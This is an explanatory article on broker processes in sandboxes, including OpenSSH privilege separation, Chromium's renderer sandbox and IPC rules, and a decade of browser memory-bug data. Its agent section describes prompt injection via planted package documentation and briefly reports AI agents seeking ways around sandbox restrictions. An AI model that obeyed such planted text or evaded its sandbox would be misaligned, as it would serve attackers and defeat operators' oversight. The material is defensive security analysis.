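# Privileged broker processes in sandboxed agent designs

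## Why a sandbox needs a privileged helper

A sandbox is a restricted environment that limits which files, networks and system functions a program can use. Browsers run web page code in sandboxes, and developers now do the same with AI agents that write and run software. Cutting a program off from everything outside its sandbox leaves it able to do little harm but also little useful work. Most sandboxes therefore depend on a second program that runs outside, has the permissions the sandboxed program lacks, and acts on its requests. This second program is called the broker, and the sandboxed process it serves is called the target.

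*Sandbox*, a design document from Chromium, the open-source project behind Google Chrome, uses "broker" more narrowly, to mean the browser process that launches and supervises sandboxed processes. In the broad sense, the word also covers egress proxies, which are servers that a sandbox's outgoing network requests must pass through, usually for filtering. It also covers daemons, which are background programs that serve requests from other programs, often with high privilege, and the host computer's services that supply a virtual machine (a simulated computer running inside a real one) with files, devices and network access.

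A sandbox escape occurs when sandboxed code causes an effect that the sandbox should have prevented. The broker is an obvious place to look for escapes because it has privileges an attacker wants and must accept messages from code the attacker may control. Evidence is needed to determine whether escapes are concentrated there, since other routes exist. *Securely deploying AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company behind the coding agent Claude Code, notes that ordinary sandboxed processes share the kernel, the core of the operating system, with the rest of the machine. A flaw in the kernel could let code escape without involving the broker.

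### Processes, privilege and messages

A process is a running program with its own memory, which the operating system protects from unrelated processes. Each process also has privilege, meaning authority over files, networks, devices and other processes. Traditional Unix systems grant privilege coarsely. The superuser can do almost anything, while an ordinary account can access little beyond its own files and processes.

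*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out eight design principles. One of them, least privilege, is that every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires, so that an accident or error does less damage. Seamons (2017), in lecture slides, traces the wording to an article Saltzer published in 1974. Another of the eight principles, complete mediation, requires a check of authority on every access to every object, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance. It depends on a foolproof way to identify the source of each request.

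Saltzer and Schroeder described protection as a wall around each object, with a door in the wall and a guard at the door. In a sandbox, the operating system provides the wall and the broker acts as the guard. But instead of letting the sandboxed process through the door, the broker often performs the action itself, so a mistaken decision takes effect with the broker's privileges.

The target and broker are separate processes that exchange requests and results through inter-process communication (IPC). These messages may travel through a channel such as a socket or through memory that both processes can access.

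*Preventing Privilege Escalation* (Provos, Friedl and Honeyman, 2003) describes a widely copied design for OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers. The process that handled each connection had to keep superuser privilege throughout, because it might need to create a terminal or sign with a secret key at any moment. A flaw anywhere in its code could therefore give an attacker control of the whole machine. The new design, called privilege separation, split this process in two. An unprivileged process handled all the network traffic, and a privileged monitor validated its requests and carried out the permitted ones. The set of permitted requests changed as the login progressed, some requests were allowed only once, and an invalid request made the monitor shut down. Mail and file-transfer programs had already used less thorough forms of privilege separation.

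After the split, 17,589 lines of OpenSSH code ran without special privilege and 8,391 ran with it. Provos and colleagues inferred that about two thirds of future programming errors would no longer give an attacker extra privilege, an estimate that assumes errors are spread fairly evenly through the code. Their better evidence is five real flaws, in OpenSSH and a compression library it used, that the new design would have contained. Some of these flaws were unknown when they wrote it. The slowdown was negligible, with a compressed login taking 0.777 seconds instead of 0.775. OpenSSH's own notes now describe privilege separation as mandatory.

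### One request, from sandbox to registry and back

A coding agent is a language model that writes code and runs commands to complete a task. While working in a sandbox without a network connection, it may need a software package, a bundle of ready-made code that developers publish on a server called a registry. The agent cannot reach the registry, so it sends a message to a helper outside the sandbox that can, requesting a particular version of the package. The helper checks the request, fetches the file and returns it.

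Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* says that sandboxed commands in Claude Code can reach the internet only through a socket connected to a proxy outside the sandbox. The proxy restricts which domains the commands can reach and asks the user about new ones.

The helper's first job is to parse the request, turning a string of bytes into a package name, a version and perhaps an address. Those bytes may be malformed or deliberately misleading. Chromium's designers treat sandboxed code as malicious from almost the moment it starts, and the same caution makes sense here. The helper must also parse the registry's reply, which comes from a server that the helper's owner may not control. Unpacking the file, or reading its list of further packages to fetch, gives the helper more input to process and so enlarges its attack surface, which is the set of all inputs through which an attacker can reach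 its code.

The helper then usually checks the request against an allowlist, a list of permitted destinations or actions, and refuses everything else. This follows another of the 1975 principles, fail-safe defaults. If someone leaves a harmless package off an allowlist, the agent's request fails and somebody soon notices, whereas a harmful package left off a list of forbidden ones gets through and probably nobody notices. Complete mediation also requires the helper to check any new address the registry redirects it to. If the helper remembers past approvals to save time, it has to discard them when an administrator changes the list.

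The more of a request the helper can read, the more specific its rules can be. Much web traffic is encrypted, and by default the proxy in Anthropic's sandbox software allows or blocks a connection based on the hostname the client supplies, without inspecting the contents. A proxy that decrypts the traffic can enforce stricter rules, but it has more to parse, and the agent's environment has to trust its certificate.

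Finally, the helper holds a network connection, perhaps a folder of stored downloads, and, for a private registry, a password or access token. A good design keeps that credential out of the sandbox. Docker, whose software runs programs in isolated environments, uses a proxy on the host computer that matches each outgoing request to a known service and inserts the real credential. The sandbox holds only a placeholder. OpenSSH's monitor similarly returned a signature on request but never the signing key.

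Besides answering requests, a broker can pass the target a handle, a reference that lets a process use an operating-system object such as a file or another process. After login, for example, OpenSSH's monitor creates a terminal that the user's process could not create for itself and passes it the handle. The target then uses the object directly, without asking the broker about each operation, so the broker must select the correct object and access rights before passing the handle.

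All this makes the helper part of the trusted computing base, which is everything that must work correctly for the system's security guarantee to hold.

### Three kinds of failure

The package helper can have a memory corruption bug, which lets input overwrite or misuse a program's memory and often lets an attacker run code in the program. Suppose the helper reads a length from the agent's message, doesn't check it, and copies more bytes than it has room for. A hostile target may be able to use that error to take control of the helper, including its network connection and its token. The allowlist then offers no protection, because the attacker's code can bypass it. Provos and colleagues foresaw that badly formed requests could be used to attack their monitor, so they checked requests strictly and allowed only a small number of types. Such a flaw is called a zero-day when an attacker uses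 it before the vendor knows of it or before a fix exists.

A helper free of memory errors can still grant a request that it should refuse. The classic form of this error is the confused deputy, a privileged program tricked into using its authority for someone who lacks it. The name comes from Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, which tells a "nearly true" story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler had permission to write in its own directory so that it could record usage statistics. Customers could name a file to receive debugging output, and one customer named the billing file, which was in the same directory. The customer had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so the debugging output replaced the billing records.

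Hardy concluded that the compiler held authority from two sources, its own permission and the customer's, and had no way to specify which one to use. The package helper could fail in the same way if the agent can choose where the download goes and the helper writes there under its own authority, because the agent could then have a file placed somewhere it cannot write to itself. A list of forbidden locations is a poor fix because someone has to extend it whenever a new sensitive file appears. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify an object and grant permission to use it. The agent would supply a capability for a folder it can already write to, and the helper would need no authority of its own for that step.

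Finally, the helper may apply its policy faithfully, but the policy may permit more than its author meant. Suppose an administrator adds a registry to the allowlist so that the agent can download packages. If the registry also accepts uploads, the agent can send private source code there. Anthropic's guide warns that the agent can send data to any domain on the list. Exempting whole programs carries a similar risk. Anthropic's documentation cautions that a broad exemption from Claude Code's sandbox covers everything the exempted tool can do. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes a case where Claude Code asked for human approval before many commands that could contact unknown domains, but exempted a network diagnostic command that could also send data out.

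It can be hard to tell a confused deputy from an overbroad policy. Hardy says the compiler's code was correct when written and became wrong only when somebody gave the compiler permission to write in the directory. It helps to ask what needs to be fixed. An overbroad allowlist needs new rules, while a confused deputy needs a better way of tying each action to the authority of whoever asked for it, and neither change would fix a memory bug.

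### When the confined program is an AI agent

An attacker has to find a programming error in OpenSSH's unprivileged process before misusing it. An AI agent can go wrong without such an error, because what it reads affects what it does. In prompt injection, an attacker plants text in that material that causes the agent to follow the attacker's instructions. For example, a package's documentation might contain an instruction to install something else as well.

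David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that prompt injection may never be fully curable. Current language models don't enforce a boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt, so he calls them "inherently confusable". An ordinary confused deputy can be properly fixed, but he thinks designers can only reduce the likelihood and impact of prompt injection in a language model. He recommends fixed safeguards outside the model that limit what the system can do.

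That advice relies heavily on the broker, which can verify that a request came from the agent's process but cannot determine whether it serves the user or whoever planted an instruction in the text the agent read. Both kinds of request arrive through the same channel in the same form, so the broker will fetch a package the user doesn't want if it is on the allowlist.

An agent may also look for a way around a restriction without being misled, as agents did in 2026 through a package service inside OpenAI (OpenAI, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, 2026). For this reason, *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats the model as a potential attacker of the trusted computing base and says the broker's interfaces should withstand it as a kernel withstands a hostile process. On this view, the defence is the same whether a forbidden action comes from an outsider's manipulation, a model's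 error or a misaligned goal.

Least privilege is harder to apply to agents than to conventional programs because an agent's task arrives in ordinary language and can change along the way. A login service, by comparison, does the same few things every day. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) proposes a new, short-lived agent for each task, which receives only the data that the task needs. But a person or program still has to work out what the task needs. An administrator who cannot predict which packages the agent will need is likely to allow too many.

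Some agents still lack the privilege separation that OpenSSH adopted more than twenty years ago. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge et al., 2026) examined four popular open-source agents, including one designed with security as a main goal and another wrapped in a protective runtime. All four enforced their file-access rules at the same privilege level as the code that processes incoming text.

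## Chromium's browser process as broker

Chrome runs as one main process, the browser process, and a changing set of helper processes. Most helpers are renderers, which turn web pages into what appears on the screen and run the pages' scripts. A renderer has to handle whatever a website sends it, so Chromium confines it in a sandbox, with the browser process as its broker. Chromium publishes the broker's code and the internal rules for developers who extend it, so outsiders can follow a request through it step by step.

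### What the broker and the target contain

On Windows the sandbox is a library that Chromium's developers build into both the broker and the target. It needs no special driver in the kernel and no administrator rights. Chromium gives the broker six responsibilities:

1. Set the policy for each target.
2. Start the targets.
3. Run the policy engine, which compares requests with the policy.
4. Run the interception manager, which patches certain Windows functions in the target so that calls to them can go to the broker.
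5. Run the message service through which targets send those calls.
6. Carry out the permitted actions on the target's behalf.

The target holds all the code the sandbox is meant to confine, plus three pieces of the sandbox library: a client for the message service, a client for the policy engine, and the interceptions. These pieces sit in the same memory as the untrusted code.

The browser process is not sandboxed on Windows. It runs with the same rights as the user who started Chrome, so it can open any of that user's files.

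### Four restrictions on a renderer

Chromium's designers let the operating system protect its own objects instead of inventing a new security model on top of it. The Windows sandbox uses four existing mechanisms.

Chromium's sandbox on Windows relies most on the token, a record attached to each process that lists its user, groups and privileges. When a process tries to open a file, Windows compares the token with the file's list of who may use it. A renderer's token has no privileges, and nearly all the groups in it can only be used to deny access. Chromium's developers consider it "near impossible" to find an existing resource that Windows would open for a process with this token.

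*A new approach to browser security* (2008), the post that introduced Chromium's sandbox, gives the keyboard, the mouse and the screen as examples of things that have no access list for Windows to check. Chromium uses two further mechanisms to cover these. One is a job object, which applies restrictions to a group of processes. Each renderer has its own job object, which stops the renderer from using the clipboard, changing display settings or starting child processes. A job object can also cap processor time and memory, but Chromium does not use it for that.

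The other mechanism is a separate desktop. Windows lets programs on the same desktop send messages to each other's windows without a security check, and attackers have used such messages against more privileged programs. Chromium therefore creates a hidden desktop and puts all the targets on it. A renderer there cannot watch the screen or send messages to windows on the user's desktop.

Finally, Windows ranks processes and objects by integrity level, from untrusted through low, medium and high to system. By default, a process can read an object ranked above it but cannot write to it. Most desktop programs run at medium, and renderers run at untrusted. Chromium's description calls this layer "a bit redundant" with the other three, but it adds almost no overhead.

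Chromium has added further restrictions as Windows has made them available. One stops renderers from calling the part of the kernel that manages windows and graphics, so an attacker can no longer reach many of the kernel flaws that might let them bypass the broker. But the protection still depends on the permissions set on the machine. For instance, drives in the old FAT format have no access lists, so hostile code in a target process can read and write files there if it can guess their paths.

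A renderer this confined can open almost nothing itself, but it needs files, shared memory and channels to other processes. The browser process provides almost all of these. It opens or creates each object under its own token, then has Windows duplicate the handle into the renderer. Windows checks access when a process opens an object, and the handle carries the rights granted at that point, so the renderer can use objects that its own token would not let it open.

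This makes each handle a small exception to the sandbox. The token offers no protection if the browser process makes a mistake here, and in 2025 attackers escaped Chrome's sandbox through a flaw in how it treated handles. Start-up carries a similar danger. Windows uses many undocumented resources while it loads a program, so a target's first thread starts with a second token that has nearly the privileges of an ordinary user's. The target gives up this token with a single irreversible call, but handles it opened earlier still work. Chromium tells developers to close sensitive ones before the call, because malware could use a leaked handle to escape.

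### A request to open a font

Some renderer code is written to open files directly, and Chromium's developers cannot always rewrite it, so the policy allows exceptions. Developers can add rules for files, named pipes (channels between programs), new processes, the registry (the Windows settings database) and synchronization objects. A typical file rule allows read-only access to files whose names match a pattern. The broker must add its rules before it starts a target and cannot change them while the target runs, so a renderer cannot cause the broker to loosen the policy.

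The list of exceptions can be very short. Chromium's *chrome://sandbox Diagnostics for Windows* (2020) shows the file rules for renderers at the time. Renderers could read the system's fonts and connect to pipes whose names began with "chrome.", and the sandbox blocked every other attempt to open a file.

Suppose code in a renderer needs to open a font file. It calls the normal Windows function for opening a file, which the interception manager has patched to run Chromium's code instead. In Chromium's source, this replacement first tries the original call. If Windows returns anything except "access denied", the replacement passes on the result without involving the broker. If Windows denies access, the replacement reads the file name and the kind of access requested, then checks whether the policy gives any reason to ask the broker. If not, access remains denied. Otherwise, the replacement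 places the request in memory shared with the broker and waits for a reply.

The target forwards any file name containing a tilde to the broker without this check, because it may be a short name that only the browser process can expand. Windows can abbreviate a long file name to a short one containing a tilde, and a rule written for the long name would not match the short one.

The broker checks the request from scratch. It first expands the name, and refuses the request if the path may contain a reparse point, a Windows feature that can redirect one location to another. It then evaluates the policy itself. The read-only rules err on the side of refusal by treating any access flag as a possible attempt to write unless Chromium's developers listed it as harmless.

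If the request passes the policy check, the broker opens the font under its own authority. It then compares the opened object with the expected name, and if they differ, it closes the file and denies access. Without this comparison, a path that led somewhere harmless during the policy check could lead somewhere else by the time the broker opened it. If they match, the broker duplicates the handle into the renderer with the same access rights and closes its own copy. The reply contains a status code and the handle, and the code that requested the font continues as if Windows had opened it normally.

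Like the compiler in Hardy's story, the broker uses its own permissions to access a resource that someone else names. So only the checks on that name prevent the renderer from acting through the broker with the user's full authority.

The interceptions and the policy check inside the target process add no security. An attacker who has taken over the renderer controls its memory, including the patched functions and the local copy of the policy, and can bypass both. Chromium's developers say that there is no practical way on Windows to stop sandboxed code from calling the operating system directly. However, the restricted token still limits direct calls, and the broker checks forged messages against its own policy. The interceptions exist for compatibility, so that unmodified code still works, and the check inside the target saves time by avoiding messages that the broker would refuse anyway.

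### Mojo and the growth of the broker

The channel that carried the font request only forwards Windows calls. Most communication between renderers and the browser process goes through Mojo, Chromium's general system for messages between processes. Mojo carries a web page's requests for the user's location, a saved password or data that the site stored on an earlier visit.

Chromium's *Intro to Mojo & Services* explains how to add a new kind of request. The developer first defines an interface, which is a list of messages with a fixed type for each piece of data. These messages travel through a pipe with a queue at each end. The developer then writes code in the browser process to handle them and registers that code in a table. Each page's connection to the browser process includes one permanent interface, BrowserInterfaceBroker, that only supplies other interfaces. When a renderer requests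 an interface by type, BrowserInterfaceBroker looks up the handler in the table. If the table has no entry for that type, the browser process treats the message as bad and terminates the renderer.

Adding a feature this way does not change the sandbox policy. The renderer keeps the same token, job object, desktop and integrity level, and its file rules still cover only fonts and pipes. But an attacker who controls the renderer can now send messages to new privileged code. Anyone who judged the sandbox by its Windows settings would miss this increase in the broker's attack surface.

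Years of new features have made Chromium's broker very large. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of where attackers can reach the memory-unsafe code in browsers, put Chrome's browser process at roughly 12 million lines, counting modules such as autofill and the password manager. That is more than a thousand times the size of OpenSSH's privileged code. The comparison is rough because a renderer cannot reach all of those lines, but a developer could read the whole of OpenSSH's monitor, which nobody could do with Chrome's browser process. Zheng and colleagues describe the code that receives messages between processes as a recurring source of memory corruption. They also note that ordinary scripts can call web functions that reach more privileged processes, so some of an attacker's data gets there even when the renderer is working properly.

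Chromium's developers have tried to shrink the browser process by moving features into separate services, each in its own process. How much this helps depends on how tightly they can confine each new process. Chromium's *Unsandboxed Processes by Platform*, last updated for Chrome 128, lists the network process as unsandboxed on Windows, Linux and Android, and the graphics process as unsandboxed on Android and on Linux outside ChromeOS.

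Chromium also has less choice about sandboxing on Android, where the operating system sets the policy. According to Chromium's *Chrome Android Sandbox Design*, a helper process there either runs in a single, very strict sandbox or has the same privileges as the browser process. A helper with the browser's privileges may still contain a crash, but it offers no protection against an attacker who takes it over. On Windows, by contrast, Chromium can give each type of process its own degree of confinement.

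### Rules for code that answers a renderer

Because so many people add interfaces to the broker, its safety depends on all of them following the same rules. Those rules start from the assumption that an attacker may already control the renderer. Chromium's *Threat Model And Defenses Against Compromised Renderers* assumes that the attacker can run any code inside the renderer's sandbox and forge any message from it. The browser process must still protect other sites' data, and Chromium treats a newly discovered flaw in that protection as a security bug that may qualify for a reward.

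This assumption would be hard to act on if one renderer held pages from several sites, because the browser process could not tell which site a message really came from. Chromium's Site Isolation therefore puts pages from different sites in different processes, so the browser process can record which site each renderer serves and limit it to that site's data.

Chromium applies the limit in several ways. Sometimes the browser process checks a claim in a renderer's message against its own records. For cookies, the small files in which sites keep login details, it gives each renderer an interface that works only for that renderer's site. This interface is close to the capabilities that Hardy recommended, because the renderer doesn't have to claim which site it is acting for. For a permission such as access to the user's location, the browser process looks up the page's origin, the web address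 that identifies the site, in its own records and ignores any origin the renderer claims.

Chromium's *Mojo “Style” Guide* turns this into instructions for programmers. Only the browser process may set policy, including sizes, addresses, permissions and access to sites. A process must validate any message from a less privileged process before acting on it, as though "a malicious adversary" had generated it. Messages in the other direction do not need this validation. The renderer should not send information the browser process already has, and a method that requires the renderer to send its own origin has "a conceptual error, and quite possibly, a vulnerability".

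In the guide's example of a download, a renderer might propose a name for a file that the user is saving. A hostile renderer could propose a path to a file that the system runs at start-up, so the browser process should accept only a bare file name. If the proposal includes a folder, the browser process should kill the renderer, because an honest renderer would never include one. Otherwise, the browser process cleans up the name and adds a folder of its own choosing. The browser process generally responds to a message that fails validation by terminating the renderer, much as OpenSSH's monitor shut down after an invalid request.

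Other rules are meant to prevent memory errors. Programmers should use specific types instead of raw strings or bytes, and design messages so that every possible value makes sense. They should also check arithmetic on any number from a renderer, because an overflow in a size calculation can make the browser process allocate too little memory.

Object lifetimes create a subtler danger. The code that answers a page's messages may keep a pointer to the browser's record of that page. A hostile renderer can send a long backlog of messages and then close the page, and the code may still be working through the backlog after the browser process has deleted the record. The pointer then leads to memory that may hold something else. Each message is valid, so checking messages would not catch the attack. The guide recommends tying the code's lifetime to the record's or using pointers that are invalidated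 when the record is deleted. Chromium later added a protected pointer type, MiraclePtr, to limit the harm when programmers do neither.

Chromium requires a specialist reviewer to approve changes to the messages between processes. Chromium's *IPC Reviews* compares the browser process to an operating system kernel and its interfaces to system calls, the requests programs make to a kernel. It gives the example of an interface that takes a web address and returns the cookies for it. An uncompromised renderer showing an email page would request only the email site's cookies, so the interface would pass any ordinary test. But a compromised renderer could request a bank's cookies.

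Reviewers look for this kind of mistake by asking which processes are at each end, what new powers the change gives to the less trusted one, and what would break if the input were malicious. They want to see an interface's implementation, because they cannot judge a handler that has not been written. Even a simple change should wait for approval. Chromium admits that reviewers often lack specialist knowledge of the feature in question and depend on its developers to explain it. It also now regards the Mojo guide as somewhat out of date and tells reviewers to follow a newer reference where the two conflict.

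The threat model also lists protections that are still missing. Chromium does not yet fully prevent a compromised renderer from faking a user's click to gain abilities such as opening unlimited pop-up windows. On Android, where memory is scarcer, only some sites get their own process, mainly those where the user has entered a password. The browser process fully trusts the renderer that displays Chrome's developer tools, because those tools are designed to read everything on the page they inspect.

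### The Rule of 2

Review can catch a bad interface, but even careful reviewers miss memory errors in complicated code. Chromium's *The Rule Of 2* addresses these errors by allowing code to have at most two of three properties: handling untrustworthy input, using an unsafe programming language, and running with high privilege. The security team will generally not approve a new feature that combines all three.

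Input is untrustworthy if it comes from an untrusted source or if its format is complicated enough to be hard to read safely. Almost anything from the internet qualifies. An unsafe language, such as C or C++, does not prevent memory errors, and most of Chromium is written in C++. A process has high privilege if it runs with the full rights of the user's account, as the browser process always does.

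The rule exists because memory errors account for most serious flaws. In March 2019, only about 5 of the 130 public critical Chromium bugs were not obviously due to memory corruption. That figure covers only the most severe bugs in one project and is more than seven years old, so it is weak evidence of how common other kinds of flaw are today.

A developer whose code would break the rule has to remove one of the properties. They can write the code in a memory-safe language such as Rust, or accept data only from a source whose identity Chrome can prove cryptographically, such as Google's own update service. The developer can also move the work into a sandboxed process, which sends the result to the browser process in a simpler form. For example, PNG images have a complicated structure, and the standard C code for reading them has had memory errors. A sandboxed process can convert a PNG into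 a plain grid of pixels. If a malicious image takes over the sandboxed process, the attacker still has to exploit the browser process's much simpler code for reading the pixels.

With that last method, some code still has to read the simpler message. Mojo's code for unpacking messages is written in C++, runs in the browser process and takes input from renderers that may be hostile, so it has all three forbidden properties. Chromium allows this exception because its developers consider C++'s speed essential here and think an equally fast, safe replacement is unlikely to arrive soon. The risky code is also small and suits fuzzing, which tests a program by feeding it huge numbers of malformed inputs. Chromium makes similar exceptions for Protobuf, another message format, and for a library that searches text for patterns.

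Some older code breaks the rule without any such exemption. Chromium gives the example of the network process on Windows, which uses C++, handles large amounts of data from the internet and does not run in a sandbox by default. Work to change that continues. The graphics process on Android and Linux seems to be another example, since it compiles programs supplied by web pages and has no sandbox there. The browser process also used to break the rule by reading JSON, a common data format, with C++ code, which Chromium has replaced with a reader in Rust.

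The rule does not prevent confused deputies. A cookie interface written in Rust could still give a bank's cookies to any renderer that requested them. Chromium makes the same point about file paths, which its code can unpack without a memory error even when they lead outside the intended folder. To prevent these mistakes, the browser process still depends on its checks of which process is making a request, and on the people who review those checks.

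## Where ten years of Chrome and Firefox memory bugs landed

Chromium's developers put so much effort into checking messages because they expect attackers to target the browser process. If escapes cluster at the boundary between sandbox and broker, most flaws that damage privileged processes should come from messages sent by less privileged ones. The survey of ten years of bug reports by Zheng and colleagues supports only the weaker claim that messages between processes are one of the main routes into privileged browser code. Another kind of input accounts for more reports.

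### Sorting the reports

Firefox has the same basic design as Chrome, with a privileged parent process that serves sandboxed renderers. Zheng and colleagues collected 2,770 Chrome reports and 1,329 Firefox reports from January 2016 to the start of December 2025. They kept the 2,233 that described memory corruption, which they say is involved in 67% of the attack chains that researchers have found in use against consumer devices.

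For each report they recorded the kind of input that triggered the bug, the component that contained it, and the privilege of the process whose memory it corrupted. They used five classes of input:

- binary files, such as images, fonts and network packets
- documents, meaning web pages and PDFs
- scripts
- user-interface gestures, such as clicks and key presses
- IPC calls, which here include requests to the kernel

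Renderers have low privilege in this scheme. Chrome's network and graphics processes have moderate privilege, the browser process has high privilege, and the kernel has the highest.

Claude Opus 4.7, a language model, labeled each report by whether it described memory corruption and which input had triggered it. Text matching supplied the rest of the data. One of the researchers, who had reported more than ten confirmed Chrome flaws, checked both labels on 100 randomly chosen reports and agreed with all of them. Full agreement on 100 reports is consistent with an error rate of up to about 3%, which is too small to change the main comparisons.

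The privilege labels are less precise than they look, because they depend on the component's name and ignore differences between operating systems. For example, Chrome's network process counts as moderately privileged even on operating systems where it runs without a sandbox.

The table shows how many reports fell into each combination of input and privilege.

| Input | Low | Moderate | High | Kernel | Total |
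|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary files | 135 | 9 | 25 | 1 | 170 |
| Documents | 773 | 126 | 151 | 1 | 1,051 |
| Scripts | 317 | 54 | 0 | 0 | 371 |
| User-interface gestures | 1 | 2 | 280 | 0 | 283 |
| IPC calls | 73 | 68 | 174 | 43 | 358 |
| All inputs | 1,299 | 259 | 630 | 45 | 2,233 |

### What the 358 IPC reports contain

Only some of the IPC reports concern a broker. Chrome's JavaScript engine has its own small sandbox inside the renderer, and 73 reports describe ways out of it. An attacker who uses one of these bugs gains access to more of the renderer's memory but is still inside the renderer. Another 78 reports involve system calls to the kernel. The remaining 207 (182 from Chrome and 25 from Firefox) involve ordinary messages from one process to a more privileged one.

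Of those 207 reports, 173 (84%) describe corruption in a high-privilege process, and the other 34 describe it in a process of moderate privilege. The percentage is high partly because Zheng and colleagues counted only messages sent to a more privileged process, which excluded bugs in low-privilege processes. Still, the corrupted process was usually the most powerful one in the browser rather than one of the helpers that developers have split off from it.

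IPC reports rose from 3 in 2016 to a peak of 93 in 2023. Reports about binary files fell from 68 in 2016 to single digits after 2018, as browsers dropped the Flash plug-in and testing of file-reading libraries improved. Zheng and colleagues conclude that attention is moving from renderers, whose simpler bugs are now well tested, to privileged code. But the yearly IPC totals combine all three kinds of report, so they don't show how much of the rise happened at the broker.

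A sandboxed renderer can still make a limited set of system calls, which gives an attacker a route through the kernel that avoids the broker entirely. Of the 78 system-call reports describing this route, 43 describe corrupted kernel memory, 34 concern a graphics process that serves virtual machines on ChromeOS (Google's operating system for laptops), and one concerns a privileged ChromeOS process.

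Reports of a message corrupting a high-privilege browser process outnumber reports of a system call corrupting the kernel by about four to one. The true gap is probably smaller, because the reports come from the browser makers' own records, and people who find a kernel flaw normally report it to the kernel's maintainers.

### How bugs reached high-privilege processes

The reports include 630 cases of memory corruption in a high-privilege browser process. Gestures account for 280 of them (44%), IPC for 174 (28%), documents for 151 (24%) and binary files for 25 (4%), so most of these bugs did not come through IPC.

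Gestures lead because the browser process handles them directly. It draws the address bar, menus and dialogs, so a click on any of these runs privileged code without a request from a renderer. About 90% of Chrome's gesture reports were use-after-free errors, in which a program keeps using memory after freeing it.

If a bug is triggered by user actions, the attacker has to persuade the victim, perhaps through a phishing page, to perform a particular sequence of them. When the sequence is too complicated or implausible, browser makers treat the bug as having no security consequences. An IPC bug requires the attacker to already control the process that sends the message, which usually takes a separate flaw.

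Chrome's gesture reports also fell from 112 in 2022 to 7 in 2025, so the gesture total overstates how common they are now. Zheng and colleagues attribute the drop to MiraclePtr. Without the gesture reports, 350 high-privilege reports remain, and IPC accounts for half of them.

Most document bugs stayed in the renderer. All 166 bugs involving PDFs did, because a script in a PDF cannot send messages to other processes. But a script in a web page can request 3D graphics, video calls or payments, and the renderer has to pass much of that work to more privileged processes. Zheng and colleagues count 485 reports involving such features, and in 46% of them the corruption happened outside the renderer. WebGL, which lets pages draw 3D graphics, produced 107 reports against the graphics process alone.

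The survey classifies a bug as a document bug if the attacker needs to control a web page, and as an IPC bug if the attacker needs to control a whole renderer. A classification based only on where hostile data entered privileged code would group many of the 151 document reports with the IPC reports. The combined total is 325, or 52% of the 630 reports.

That is an upper limit on the broker's share. Firefox's graphics process counts as highly privileged because it is sandboxed only on Windows, so some of the 325 bugs were probably there and not in the parent process. The share of privileged memory bugs that crossed the boundary is therefore between about a quarter and a half, depending on how strictly one defines the boundary.

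Seven of the 25 bugs from binary files came from Firefox code that reads websites' security certificates inside the parent process. Chrome had no equivalent bugs. Chromium's Rule of 2 forbids what Firefox does here, which is to process untrusted input with memory-unsafe code in a privileged process.

### Carrying messages and acting on them

Zheng and colleagues matched 119 of Chrome's IPC reports to locations in Chromium's source code. Only 7 were in the code that carries messages between processes, which includes Mojo. The other 112 were in the code that receives and acts on messages, and 89 of those were in two directories of the browser process.

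The low count somewhat supports Chromium's decision to exempt Mojo's unpacking code from the Rule of 2. But a small body of code would have fewer bugs than a large one even if both were equally well written, and the survey does not compare the two parts by bugs per line of code.

Fuzzing has also covered them unequally. A fuzzer automatically generates test inputs, either by altering existing examples or by building new ones from a description of the format, then runs the program on each and checks for errors. Memory errors do not always cause a crash, so developers usually add a tool such as AddressSanitizer, which stops the program as soon as it misuses memory. Many fuzzers also record which code each input reaches and use the inputs that reach new code as starting points for more. To test one part of a large program, a developer writes a harness, a short piece of code that feeds the fuzzer's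 inputs to that part.

Line coverage is the percentage of a program's lines that ran during testing. Chromium's fuzzers cover about 55% of the message-carrying code, 15% and 28% of the two browser-process directories, 20% of a directory of shared components, and 36% of the services that run in separate processes. A fuzzer cannot find a bug in a line that never runs, and a line that has run once may still fail with different data or timing. Zheng and colleagues treat anything under 30% as poorly tested, but acknowledge that this threshold is only a working choice.

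The receiving code is hard to fuzz partly because it is deep inside the browser. Fuzzing the whole browser is slow and rarely reaches the code that handles a particular message. Many parts of that code also have no harness of their own. Existing Mojo fuzzers fill some optional parts of a message with default values, which leaves the code for other values untested.

Academic researchers have mostly studied parts of the browser other than IPC. Zheng and colleagues found twenty fuzzers for JavaScript and WebAssembly, a compact code format for web pages, presented at leading conferences, but only one for IPC, and it tests the JavaScript engine's inner sandbox rather than the browser process. So automated tests have explored the browser process least, even though it has the most known IPC bugs, and it probably contains many more that nobody has reported.

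### Counts follow the search

The data include only bugs that somebody looked for, found and reported. Shaders, small programs that run on a graphics processor, account for 59 reports over the decade, and 33 of those date from 2024, mostly because one academic project built new test harnesses for code that nobody had tested properly. Better searching may also explain part of the rise in IPC reports.

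Mozilla fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month in Firefox during 2025 and 423 in April 2026, according to its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026). Most of the increase came from language models that search the code and write tests to confirm what they find. Chrome saw a similar surge, with versions 149 and 150 together fixing 1,072 security bugs, more than the previous 23 versions combined, according to SecurityWeek.

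In early experiments, Mozilla asked a model specifically to find sandbox escapes, which Mozilla describes as "notoriously difficult to find with fuzzing". Of the twelve sample reports it has published from the effort, at least three involve a compromised renderer using IPC to corrupt the parent process. Mozilla calls the selection "somewhat arbitrary", so the sample is not evidence of what share of Firefox's bugs are of this kind. But serious bugs of this kind did survive the decade that Zheng and colleagues studied, and a similar survey that included 2026 might find quite different proportions.

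The survey leaves out Safari because Apple's public records don't describe the bugs. The results may not apply to Safari, since its most privileged process handles some helper tasks that Chrome and Firefox run at moderate privilege.

### Errors that corrupt no memory

Zheng and colleagues collected 4,099 reports and set aside 1,866 because they did not describe memory corruption. Arghire (2026) found in *Memory Bugs Account for Most of Chrome's 353 New Security Fixes* that memory errors were still the larger group in Chrome 156. But a count of memory errors leaves out confused deputies and other logic errors.

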